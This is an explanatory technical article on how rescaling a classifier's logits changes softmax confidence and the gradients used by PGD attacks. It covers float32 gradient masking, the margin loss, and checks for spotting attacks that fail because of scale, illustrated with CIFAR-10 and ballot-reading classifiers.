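# Logit scaling attacks and how softmax confidence can hide adversarial vulnerability

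## What a robustness test measures and where softmax enters

A logit scaling attack tests how well a classifier withstands inputs deliberately altered to make it err. The classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images, computes a raw score called a logit for each class and picks the class with the highest. The tester multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, crafts altered images against this rescaled copy, and then tries them on the original model. The multiplication leaves the model's decisions unchanged but alters how confident it appears, and the most common attacks use that confidence to choose how to alter an image. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, used the method on the GAIRAT defence, and the model's measured accuracy under attack fell by about ten percentage points.

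### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If the model correctly assigns an input x to class y, then another valid input x′ is an adversarial example for x when it lies within a distance ε of x and the model assigns it to a class other than y.

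For images, the distance is usually ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a range of 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all the colour values at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. Papers often round this limit to 0.031.

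Real attackers do not have to follow this rule. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this description of the attacker highly limited, but defends it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing the test does not imply that a model will also hold up under those conditions.

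A test must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the model returns confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, where it returns only labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that labels can be enough. They used labels from a commercial image classifier to train a substitute network, then attacked the substitute, and the commercial model misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. Robustness tests still usually assume white-box access, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands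 one with less, but not necessarily the other way around.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. The tester runs the attack on each test image and counts the image as a failure if the attack finds an adversarial example, and as a success otherwise. Anyone can verify a failure by feeding the altered image to the model, but an image counted as a success may still have an adversarial example within the perturbation limit that the attack missed. The test can therefore overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. A robust accuracy of 60% means that accuracy under the worst possible attack is at most 60%, and it could be zero.

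A random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand images gives a fair estimate of ordinary accuracy, because accuracy is an average. Random sampling reveals little about a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, a flaw that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing. A tester who wants a guarantee has to prove a lower bound on robustness. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe this approach as sound but substantially harder to carry out, so most published figures come from attacks.

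The gap between the two bounds can be very large. Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, even though the defended networks were no weaker than before.

### From logits to a loss

An attack that uses gradients needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the image changes. The predicted label does not work because it stays the same under almost every small change and then jumps. The attacker therefore raises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an input whose true class is known. The standard loss is computed from the output of a function called softmax.

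Write z_k for the logit of class k, and K for the number of classes. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest of these is the model's softmax confidence. It can be read as the probability of being right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their day had an average confidence substantially above their accuracy. They favoured correcting this by dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. This is the same as multiplying by a scale factor α = 1/T, so a high temperature means a small scale and low confidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write β for the multiplier,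 and Croce and Hein in one experiment divide by a number that they call α. Below, α always multiplies the logits.

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the true class y:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Most classifiers are trained by lowering the cross-entropy, and most attacks work by raising it. But cross-entropy is only loosely related to whether the model is right. Suppose a three-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.34 and each of the others 0.33. The label is correct and the cross-entropy is 1.08. If the model instead gives the true class 0.49, one rival 0.51 and the third class almost nothing, the label is wrong but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.71.

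The margin loss follows the decision itself. It is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class:

margin loss = max(z_i : i ≠ y) − z_y

Ties aside, this margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who compared seven attack objectives. A version of the margin, computed on the logits, performed best, and cross-entropy, until then the usual suggestion, performed worst.

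### How the standard attack moves

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack behind most published robustness figures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the common yardstick. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit. At each step the attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image, which has one entry for every colour value: positive if raising that value would raise the loss, negative if it would lower it. The update is

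x_new = Π( x_old + η · sign(g) )

Here η is the step size, and sign turns each entry of g into +1, −1 or 0. The projection Π returns the result to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each colour value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. (The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.) A typical configuration, called PGD-20, takes 20 steps of size ε/4 from one random start.

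The usual ℓ∞ form of PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the entry's size has no effect on the step. Entries of 1,000 and 0.0001 both move their colour values by η, while an entry of exactly zero leaves its colour value unchanged. In theory, merely shrinking the gradient should therefore not affect PGD, as long as the entries do not round to zero.

Mądry and colleagues had good evidence for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. They had tested their own networks, some trained normally and some with their defence, using the cross-entropy loss. Their evidence doesn't establish whether the conjecture holds for models trained in other ways, so the question arises again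 with each new defence.

Their defence was adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images in place of clean ones. In symbols, with θ for the model's parameters and δ for the change to the image, the training procedure seeks

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates afresh for each batch of images, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their 2017 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack at the 8/255 limit. Robust accuracy has risen considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for the same data and limit, all scored with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Their mean robust accuracy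 is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. These robust accuracies are also upper bounds on the true values, though they come from a harder test than PGD alone. The robust models are on average 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

### Rescaling changes the confidence and nothing else

Take any classifier with logits z(x), and build a second one with logits αz(x) for some α above 0. For every input x and every pair of classes i and j:

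αz_i(x) > αz_j(x) exactly when z_i(x) > z_j(x),

so the largest logit belongs to the same class in both models, and both give x the same label.

An adversarial example is an input within ε of the original input that receives a wrong label. Since the two models assign the same label to every input, they have the same adversarial examples and the same accuracy under the worst possible attack. If a test gives them different robust accuracies, the difference comes from the attack.

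But confidence can take almost any value. As α shrinks towards 0, softmax approaches the uniform distribution, which gives each class a probability of 1/K. As α grows, the probability of the top class approaches 1 if a single class has the highest logit. The table shows this for an input with logits 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one.

| Scale factor α | Logits after scaling | Label | Softmax confidence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
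|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | correct | 0.337 | 1.09 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | correct | 0.665 | 0.41 | −1 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | correct | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −10 |

Every row uses the same image, at the same distance from the nearest image that the model would label differently. A reader who saw only the confidence column might think the third model was far safer than the first. The margin loss also grows with α, but its sign doesn't change, so it still reliably indicates whether the model is right.

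Mattei and Loureiro prove that positive scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that leaves every decision unchanged. They also show that a tester can apply it without access to the logits. Multiplying the logarithms of the probabilities by α and applying softmax again gives the same result, as long as the computer has not rounded those probabilities to 0 or 1.

Confidence alone does not measure how far an input lies from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes. Within a single model, however, the gap between the top two logits can still put inputs in the same order as their true distances from the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, a 2024 paper on robust classifiers, calls such a model margin-consistent. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor α does not change the order of these gaps, so the model stays margin-consistent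 at any α, and the gaps can still identify its most fragile decisions. But confirming margin consistency requires measuring real distances for each model, and the property does not justify comparing confidence between models.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Papernot and colleagues used the term in 2016 for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and showed that an attacker could get around them by using a substitute model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, found that seven relied on a form of masking, and broke six of those completely and the other partially. Masking can also arise unintentionally, including through softmax. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports classifiers,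 trained on voting data, whose two output probabilities were often exactly 1 and 0. The limited precision of computer arithmetic then produced gradients of zero, leaving the attack without a direction to follow. As Carlini and colleagues stress, masking may stop an attack without removing any adversarial examples.

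## How the scale of the logits changes the attack's gradient

Multiplying the logits by α doesn't change which inputs are adversarial examples, but it can change whether PGD finds them. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, and α changes both the size and the direction of that gradient. The change in size matters only if the computer rounds part of the gradient to zero. The direction changes because α affects how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. PGD can therefore fail because a model's logits are too large or too small, and the correction is to scale them down in the first case and up in the second.

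### Separating size from direction

The cross-entropy of the scaled logits, with y for the true class, is

CE(αz) = −αz_y + log(exp(αz_1) + … + exp(αz_K))

Write p_k for the probability that softmax gives to class k after the scaling, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the image. Differentiating the logarithm produces the gradient of every logit, weighted by that class's probability:

∇CE(αz) = α · ( −∇z_y + p_1∇z_1 + … + p_K∇z_K )

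The true class appears twice in the bracket, and its two terms combine to −(1 − p_y)∇z_y. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to exactly 1 − p_y, so this term can be divided among them in proportion:

∇CE(αz) = α · Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), summed over the wrong classes i

Croce and Hein give an equivalent formula for unscaled logits, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, give one that includes the multiplier. One more step separates size from direction. Let q_i = p_i / (1 − p_y), which is class i's share of the probability that softmax gives to wrong classes. These shares add up to 1, and

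∇CE(αz) = α(1 − p_y) · Σ q_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

Each ∇(z_i − z_y) is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the true class and wrong class i. The sum is the average of these directions, weighted by the shares.

The factor α(1 − p_y) is a positive number that multiplies every entry of the gradient, so it drops out of ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the signs of the entries. Attacks under an ℓ2 limit, which bounds the straight-line distance between images, usually divide the gradient by its length, and this also removes the factor. With unlimited numerical precision, α would affect PGD only through the shares.

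The shares have a simple formula of their own:

q_i = exp(αz_i) / Σ exp(αz_j), summed over the wrong classes j

This is a softmax over only the wrong classes, so it does not depend on the true logit. The ratio between the shares of two wrong classes i and j is exp(α(z_i − z_j)). As α falls towards 0, every such ratio approaches 1, so each wrong class gets a share of 1/(K − 1) and the attack weights them all equally. As α grows, the wrong class with the highest logit, the runner-up, increasingly outweighs the rest. In the limit, only the runner-up has any weight, and the attack's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the margin loss.

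Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, describe the same effect in terms of temperature. A low temperature (large α) concentrates the gradient on the wrong class that the model most easily confuses with the true one, while a high temperature spreads it over all classes. They derived this for training and then looked at the gradient that PGD follows. They note that if no wrong class stands out for an image, this gradient points towards all the wrong classes at once.

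### Underconfident models and a diffuse direction

Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a logit of 1.0, the runner-up 0.8 and each of the other eight classes 0.5. The table shows how the gradient changes with α.

| Scale factor α | Softmax confidence | Runner-up's share | Share of each other wrong class | Size factor α(1 − p_y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 11% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 15% | 14% | 11% | 0.85 |
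| 10 | 84% | 72% | 4% | 1.59 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 0.0000002 |

At α = 1, the runner-up is by far the closest rival, but 86% of the gradient's direction comes from the eight classes ranked below it and only 14% from the runner-up itself.

This can send individual steps in the wrong direction. Suppose that raising one colour value closes the runner-up's gap at a rate of 4 and widens the gap of each other wrong class at a rate of 1. At α = 1 the weighted average is 0.14 × 4 − 0.86 × 1, or about −0.3, so PGD lowers the colour value and moves the image away from the runner-up. At α = 10 the average is 0.72 × 4 − 0.28 × 1, or about +2.6, so PGD raises it. Because the step depends only on the sign of the average, the wrong step at α = 1 is as large as the correct step at α = 10.

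Nothing about this gradient looks faulty. Its entries are comfortably above zero, the image moves at every step and the cross-entropy rises. The attack is simply raising a quantity that differs from the one that decides the label. The cross-entropy of the scaled logits equals log(1 + exp(αM)), where

M = (1/α) · log( Σ exp(αz_i) ) − z_y, summed over the wrong classes i

Cross-entropy rises exactly when M does, so maximizing one maximizes the other. M is a smoothed version of the margin loss that is never below it and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1)/α. For ten classes, the gap can reach 2.2 at α = 1 but only 0.22 at α = 10. In the example, the true margin loss is −0.2, while M is +1.74 at α = 1 and −0.17 at α = 10. At α = 1, the attack can therefore increase M by raising the logits of eight classes that are unlikely to become the prediction. Extra iterations do not correct this, because they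 only bring the image closer to the maximum of M rather than that of the margin loss.

The number of classes matters as well. If the runner-up leads all the other wrong classes by a distance d, its share is

1 / (1 + (K − 2) · exp(−αd))

This passes one half when αd = log(K − 2). With the example's lead of 0.3, α must be about 7 for ten classes and about 23 for a thousand. The same lead and α can therefore give a fairly sharp direction on a dataset with few classes and a very diffuse one on a dataset with many.

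The attack works less well when the scaled differences among the wrong classes' logits are small, and low confidence alone doesn't show that they are. If the true class and one rival both have logits of 1 and the other eight classes have −10, confidence is only 50%, but the rival has almost 100% of the wrong-class probability, so the gradient's direction is already sharp. A model whose logits are all close together usually has both low confidence and a diffuse gradient direction.

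For such a model, the remedy is to multiply the logits by more than 1, as Hitaj and colleagues did with GAIRAT, using α = 10. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports tests at α = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on GAIRAT and on MAIL, another defence that gives training examples unequal weights. Robust accuracy tended to fall as α rose for both.

### Overconfident models and lost precision

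The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The direction at α = 100 is as sharp as it can be, but the size factor has fallen to 0.0000002. This would not affect the sign step in exact arithmetic, but computers usually store these numbers in float32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision. Float32 cannot distinguish numbers close to 1 that differ by much less than 0.0000001, although it can represent positive numbers as small as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

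Softmax reaches the first of these limits when the model is confident and correct. To prevent overflow, software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before taking exponentials. The true class then adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and each wrong class adds exp(−gap), where the gap is its scaled distance below the true logit. When the gap reaches about 17, the wrong classes' terms are too small to change the computed sum, so p_y becomes exactly 1 and the true-class term of the gradient, p_y − 1, becomes exactly 0.

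*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts this threshold at 16.6, measured as the gap between the true logit and a combined score for all the wrong ones. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 16, using a slightly stricter criterion for the gap to the runner-up.

The terms for the wrong classes survive beyond that point. The software computes each of them directly as a small number close to 0, where float32 still has precision to spare. The gradient that reaches the image is then

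α · Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

where it should be α · Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y). The part that lowers the true logit is missing. Barron and colleagues give the example of a three-class model with logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is the true one. Standard software returns a gradient of 0 for the true class, when the correct value is about −3 × 10⁻⁸. The other two classes keep their correct gradients of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each.

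For a sign attack, this distortion can be worse than a weak gradient, because the remaining terms still produce full-size steps, which may go in the wrong direction. Suppose that raising a colour value raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's logit at a rate of 3. Raising the value would widen the gap between the logits, so PGD should lower it. But with the true-class term missing, the computed gradient contains only the runner-up's +1, so PGD raises the colour value.

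At a still larger gap, the wrong-class terms also become zero. The smallest positive number float32 can represent is about exp(−103), so every wrong-class probability rounds to 0 once the gap is slightly above 103. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack doesn't move the image from its starting point.

| Scaled gap between the true class and the wrong classes | True-class term | Wrong-class terms | What PGD does in float32 |
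|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | present | present | follows the intended direction |
| About 17 to 103 | exactly 0 | very small but positive | takes full steps in a distorted direction |
| Above about 103 | exactly 0 | exactly 0 | does not move |

The boundaries are approximate. From a gap of about 87, float32 starts to lose digits in the smallest probabilities, and some hardware replaces such numbers with zero. Carrying the terms back through the network's layers can shrink them further, so the gradient's entry for a colour value may reach zero before the gap reaches 103. Gradients can also vanish without any rescaling, as in two of the ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot*.

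The ten-class example falls in each of the table's three rows as α increases. The gap between its top two logits is 0.2, so α = 10 gives a scaled gap of 2 and a sound gradient. At α = 100 the gap is 20 and the gradient's direction is distorted. At α = 520 the gap is 104 and the gradient is zero.

At lower precision, the distortion starts at a smaller gap. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, Barron and colleagues put the first threshold at a gap of 5.5, which corresponds to a confidence of only 99.6%. In the 64-bit format float64, it is 36.7. Liu and colleagues found that converting only the logits and the loss computation to float64 removed certain sudden jumps in training loss, so the fault was in the loss computation, not the network. Barron and colleagues instead rewrote the computation so that the true-class term is always minus the sum of the wrong-class terms, which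 keeps the gradient accurate up to a gap of about 88. Both groups studied training, but an attack on the cross-entropy starts from the same gradients at the logits, so either change should narrow or remove the distorted range there too, though neither makes a diffuse direction sharper.

A tester can also avoid the problem by choosing α below 1, which shrinks every gap in proportion. Small values of α add little numerical risk, because the size factor shrinks only in proportion to α as α falls, whereas it shrinks exponentially as α grows. Yu and colleagues show that the worst-case relative rounding error is smallest where the size factor reaches its maximum, between these extremes. In the ten-class example the maximum lies near α = 5, where the runner-up's share is only 37%, so the scale at which the computer calculates the gradient most accurately does not give the sharpest direction.

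### An experiment with logits divided by up to 1,000

In 2020, Croce and Hein demonstrated the overconfident failure on a CIFAR-10 network that another group had published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 (α = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in the notation used here). At each scale, they ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, on 1,000 test images. They recorded the robust accuracy and, for correctly classified images, the percentage of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

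At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The network's weights, its decisions and the attack's step rule stayed the same, so the scale alone accounts for the difference.

Their other tests of the same network show how large the error was. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. They attacked it at its original scale with seven versions of the cross-entropy attack, including three with fixed step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε, and accuracy fell to 78.94% every time. An attack following a usable gradient would be unlikely to give identical results with step sizes that differ by a factor of twenty. The small drop in accuracy probably came from the random starting points. On the same unscaled network, PGD on the margin loss,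 which involves no exponentials, reduced accuracy to about 40%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

Yu and colleagues retested the network in 2025, using PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a gradually shrinking step size. The network's accuracy was 79.12% when PGD maximized cross-entropy, 40.07% when it maximized the margin loss, and 39.77% under AutoAttack. Five years of refinements to PGD's update steps had not helped the cross-entropy attack, because the problem was the loss it maximized.

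The direction of the scaling is easy to misread because papers define α differently. Croce and Hein divide the logits by α, so a larger α removes zeros from the gradient in their 2020 experiment. Hitaj and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that a larger α removes zeros, but they multiply the logits by α, so in their notation a smaller α removes them.

The gap was even larger for a second network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a CIFAR-10 defence that used a new training loss instead of adversarial training. PGD on the cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit. Dividing the logits by one million reduced this to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. Unless the original logits differed by hundreds of thousands, this division gave all the wrong classes nearly equal shares. The attack's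 direction was then about as diffuse as possible, but the attack still broke the model. A diffuse direction evidently does not protect a network that has little robustness. It matters more for networks with some real resistance, where the attack has to use its limited perturbation efficiently.

Both failures can affect a single image, because the true logit affects the gradient's size but not the shares. Suppose the true logit is 30, the runner-up 0.2 and the other eight classes 0. At α = 1 the gap is almost 30, inside the distorted range, and the runner-up's share is only 13%. Bringing the gap below 17 requires α below about 0.57, which spreads the direction even more evenly. Giving the runner-up half of the direction requires α above 10, which widens the gap past 300 and reduces the gradient to zero. No value of α corrects both failures in float32, so the tester would have to compute the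 margin from the logits, without softmax.

### Why the runner-up is not always the best target

It may seem that an attacker with unlimited precision should choose the largest possible α, and so pursue the runner-up alone. But the runner-up is the closest wrong class in terms of logits, and an attacker needs the one that takes the smallest change to the image. Croce and Hein estimate that change by treating the network as linear near the current image. The distance to the boundary with class i is then approximately

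(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇(z_i − z_y)‖

For an ℓ∞ limit, the length in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum measures how quickly the gap closes when every colour value moves at once, each in the direction that narrows the gap.

Suppose the runner-up trails the true class by 0.2 and the gradient of that gap has length 4. The runner-up's boundary is then about 0.05 away, outside the usual limit of 0.031. Another class trails by 0.5, but the gradient of its gap has length 25, so its boundary is only 0.02 away and the attacker could reach it. An attack that pursued only the runner-up would miss this adversarial example. Changing α cannot correct the ranking, because α multiplies both the gap and the length and cancels out of the distance. The cross-entropy weights the wrong classes by their logits alone, so at every α it gives the runner-up at least as much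 weight as the class that is easier to reach.

An attacker can get around this by targeting several wrong classes in turn. Croce and Hein compared two versions of an attack that uses a scale-free relative of the margin loss. One version started from five random points and targeted whichever wrong class currently had the highest logit. The other made nine runs, each targeting a different wrong class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the version with fixed targets found more adversarial examples in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one network it reduced robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. Some of the advantage may come from making nine runs instead of five. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fixed targets did slightly worse on six of nine networks.

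An attack that concentrates on the runner-up class also tends to stay with it, because each step raises that class relative to the true one. This can happen even if the runner-up's boundary lies just outside the limit. With a moderate α, other classes continue to influence the gradient for longer. The 2025 results of Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested a cross-entropy attack that rescales the logits at every step so that the top two differ by exactly 1. Robust accuracy was lower under this attack than under the margin loss on 29 of 30 networks. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 45.75% with cross-entropy at the original scale, 45.81% with the margin loss and 43.57% with the rescaled cross-entropy.

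Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to smaller rounding errors. That explanation fits the network from the 2020 experiment, where the rescaled attack removed almost 39 percentage points more than plain cross-entropy. It is less convincing for a network with moderate logits. At a gap of 5, for example, float32 holds 1 − p_y to about five significant digits, so rounding can reverse few of the gradient's signs. There, the gains more likely come from a change in how the gradient weights the wrong classes. That would also explain why the rescaled attack did better than the margin loss, which does not have the rounding problem.

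## Checking whether an attack has failed because of confidence

A model may have high robust accuracy because it resists attack, or only because the attack followed a faulty gradient. Logits that are too large produce different signs from logits that are too small, so a tester needs several checks to recognise both. The table lists the usual signs when PGD attacks the cross-entropy at the model's original scale.

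| Check | Logits too large | Logits too small |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exactly zero gradients | high once the gaps approach 100 | normal |
| Logit gaps | true class leads by more than about 17 | wrong classes lie close together |
| Accuracy at the largest ε | often stays above zero | usually falls to zero |
| Margin-loss attack | often far stronger than cross-entropy | often somewhat stronger |
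| Transferred attack | may beat the white-box attack | rarely beats it |
| More iterations | little change | little change |

### Inspecting the gradients and the logits

The easiest check is to record, at every step of PGD, what share of the gradient's entries are exactly zero. If all of them are, that step cannot change the image. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined networks whose internal units were at the flat ends of their range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, succeeded less often as the number of zero entries rose. In one such network, even the nonzero entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, and may have been only rounding errors. A count of zeros misses these entries, so the tester should record their sizes too. Counting zeros also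 does not detect a diffuse gradient direction.

Two logit gaps are worth plotting across the test images. The true class's lead over the runner-up shows whether float32 is losing part of the gradient, and the runner-up's lead over the other wrong classes shows whether the gradient is spread across several classes. Softmax confidence is a poor substitute for the first gap because leads of 20 and 200 both round to 1.0 in float32.

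Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that many of the images on which FGSM failed had a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁸, which implies that the correct class's logit exceeded every other by more than 18. They tried two remedies, dividing the logits by a constant and aiming the attack at the second most likely class. Aiming at the second most likely class generally worked better. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, it raised the success rate by up to 11 percentage points for FGSM and 4.5 for PGD.

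A large logit lead is a warning that the attack may have failed because of confidence, but the model may also be hard to attack at the chosen ε. The tester needs a different attack to find out.

### Raising the perturbation limit

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against ε, increasing ε until the success rate reaches 100%. At ε = 255/255 every image is permitted, so the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and robust accuracy should be zero. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treated a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 as a clear sign of gradient masking. The defence's code took a logarithm, applied softmax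 and then took another logarithm, which is numerically unstable.

Accuracy should also never rise as the perturbation limit ε grows, because a larger limit still permits every image that a smaller one did. A rise means that the attack missed adversarial examples within the larger limit.

An attack can fail because of confidence even when the curve of accuracy against ε looks normal. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) tested networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, which saves memory and computation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD left two of these networks with 26.98% and 47.32% accuracy, while ordinary networks of the same designs kept almost none. The curve still looked normal, which Gupta and Ajanthan attribute to PGD's random starting point. A larger ε allows a start further from the original image, where the gradient may be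 usable again. After they rescaled the logits, PGD reduced both binary networks to 0% accuracy, showing that neither was robust.

An underconfident model would probably also pass this check. Its gradient is inefficient but still moves the image, so the attack succeeds once ε is large enough.

### Changing the loss or the source of the attack

The most direct test for a problem of scale is to run PGD with both the cross-entropy loss and the margin loss, using the same starting points, step sizes and number of steps. Both attacks search the same set of permitted images, so if the margin-loss attack finds many more adversarial examples, the cross-entropy attack has missed examples that exist.

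Agreement between the two attacks is weaker evidence. Both backpropagate through the same network, so a noisy or non-differentiable component can make both fail. The margin objective is also not always better. As the previous section showed, it can do worse when a class other than the runner-up is easy to reach. The tester should keep both sets of results and count the model as failing on an image if either attack succeeds.

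A transferred attack uses images crafted on a similar model, so it doesn't need the target's gradients. If those images succeed where the white-box attack failed, the target's gradients are misleading, whatever the cause. This check revealed the problem in the binary networks, which were fooled more often by images crafted on an ordinary network than by images crafted on the binary networks themselves. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeds. They also recommend attacks that estimate a direction from the model's outputs without computing gradients. If either kind of attack fails, that does little to rule out misleading gradients, since both normally do worse than a working white-box attack.

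### Why more iterations can miss the problem

Another common check is to double the number of iterations and see whether more attacks succeed. This detects attacks that stop too early. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. Its accuracy was 7.11% after 5 steps of PGD but less than 0.1% after 100 steps.

When the gradient is zero, the image after 1,000 steps is the same as the image after 10. Accuracy stays level as the iterations increase, as it would if the attack had found the best image available. With a diffuse gradient, the image does change, but it moves towards the maximum of the wrong quantity, and the attack again appears to have converged.

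Restarting the attack from new random points helps a little, because some starts may land where the gradient is usable. The binary network that kept 47.32% accuracy after one start still kept 38.49% after 20 starts, whereas rescaling reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Robust accuracy can also look stable while the gradients deteriorate during training. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. In an unstable run, accuracy under 10 steps of PGD fluctuated only slightly, while two measures computed from the attack's gradients changed sharply within the same epoch (one pass through the training data). One of them, FOSC, measures how close the attack has come to a local maximum of the loss. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses FOSC in a tool that screens models before a full attack, and reports that the tool was right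 about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure accounts for false alarms but not for masked models the tool missed.

### Ballot readers with no defence

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these checks to classifiers trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The images were 40 by 50 pixels, and the two classes were mark and non-mark. One training set contained 42,679 plain bubbles, either blank or clearly filled. A second added 423,703 "swatches", artificial marks close to the borderline. The six classifiers had no defence against adversarial examples, and none came from a real voting machine.

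The researchers first ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 500 marks and 500 non-marks that the model had classified correctly. They counted a gradient as zero when its largest entry was exactly zero. ResNet-20, trained on plain bubbles, had a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 images. A smaller network had zero gradients for all 500 marks but none of the non-marks, so a tester who sampled only non-marks would have missed the problem.

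Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause with one of the swatches, a mark to which ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "non-mark". The gap is 97.8, so the probability of the wrong class should be

exp(−97.8) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴³

The computed value was zero, which can happen on some hardware once the gap exceeds about 87. The probability of the true class rounded to 1, so both terms of the gradient were zero.

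Dividing the logits by 10 (α = 0.1) gives 4.9218 and −4.8582. The gap is now 9.78, and the probability of the wrong class becomes

exp(−9.78) / (1 + exp(−9.78)) ≈ 0.00006

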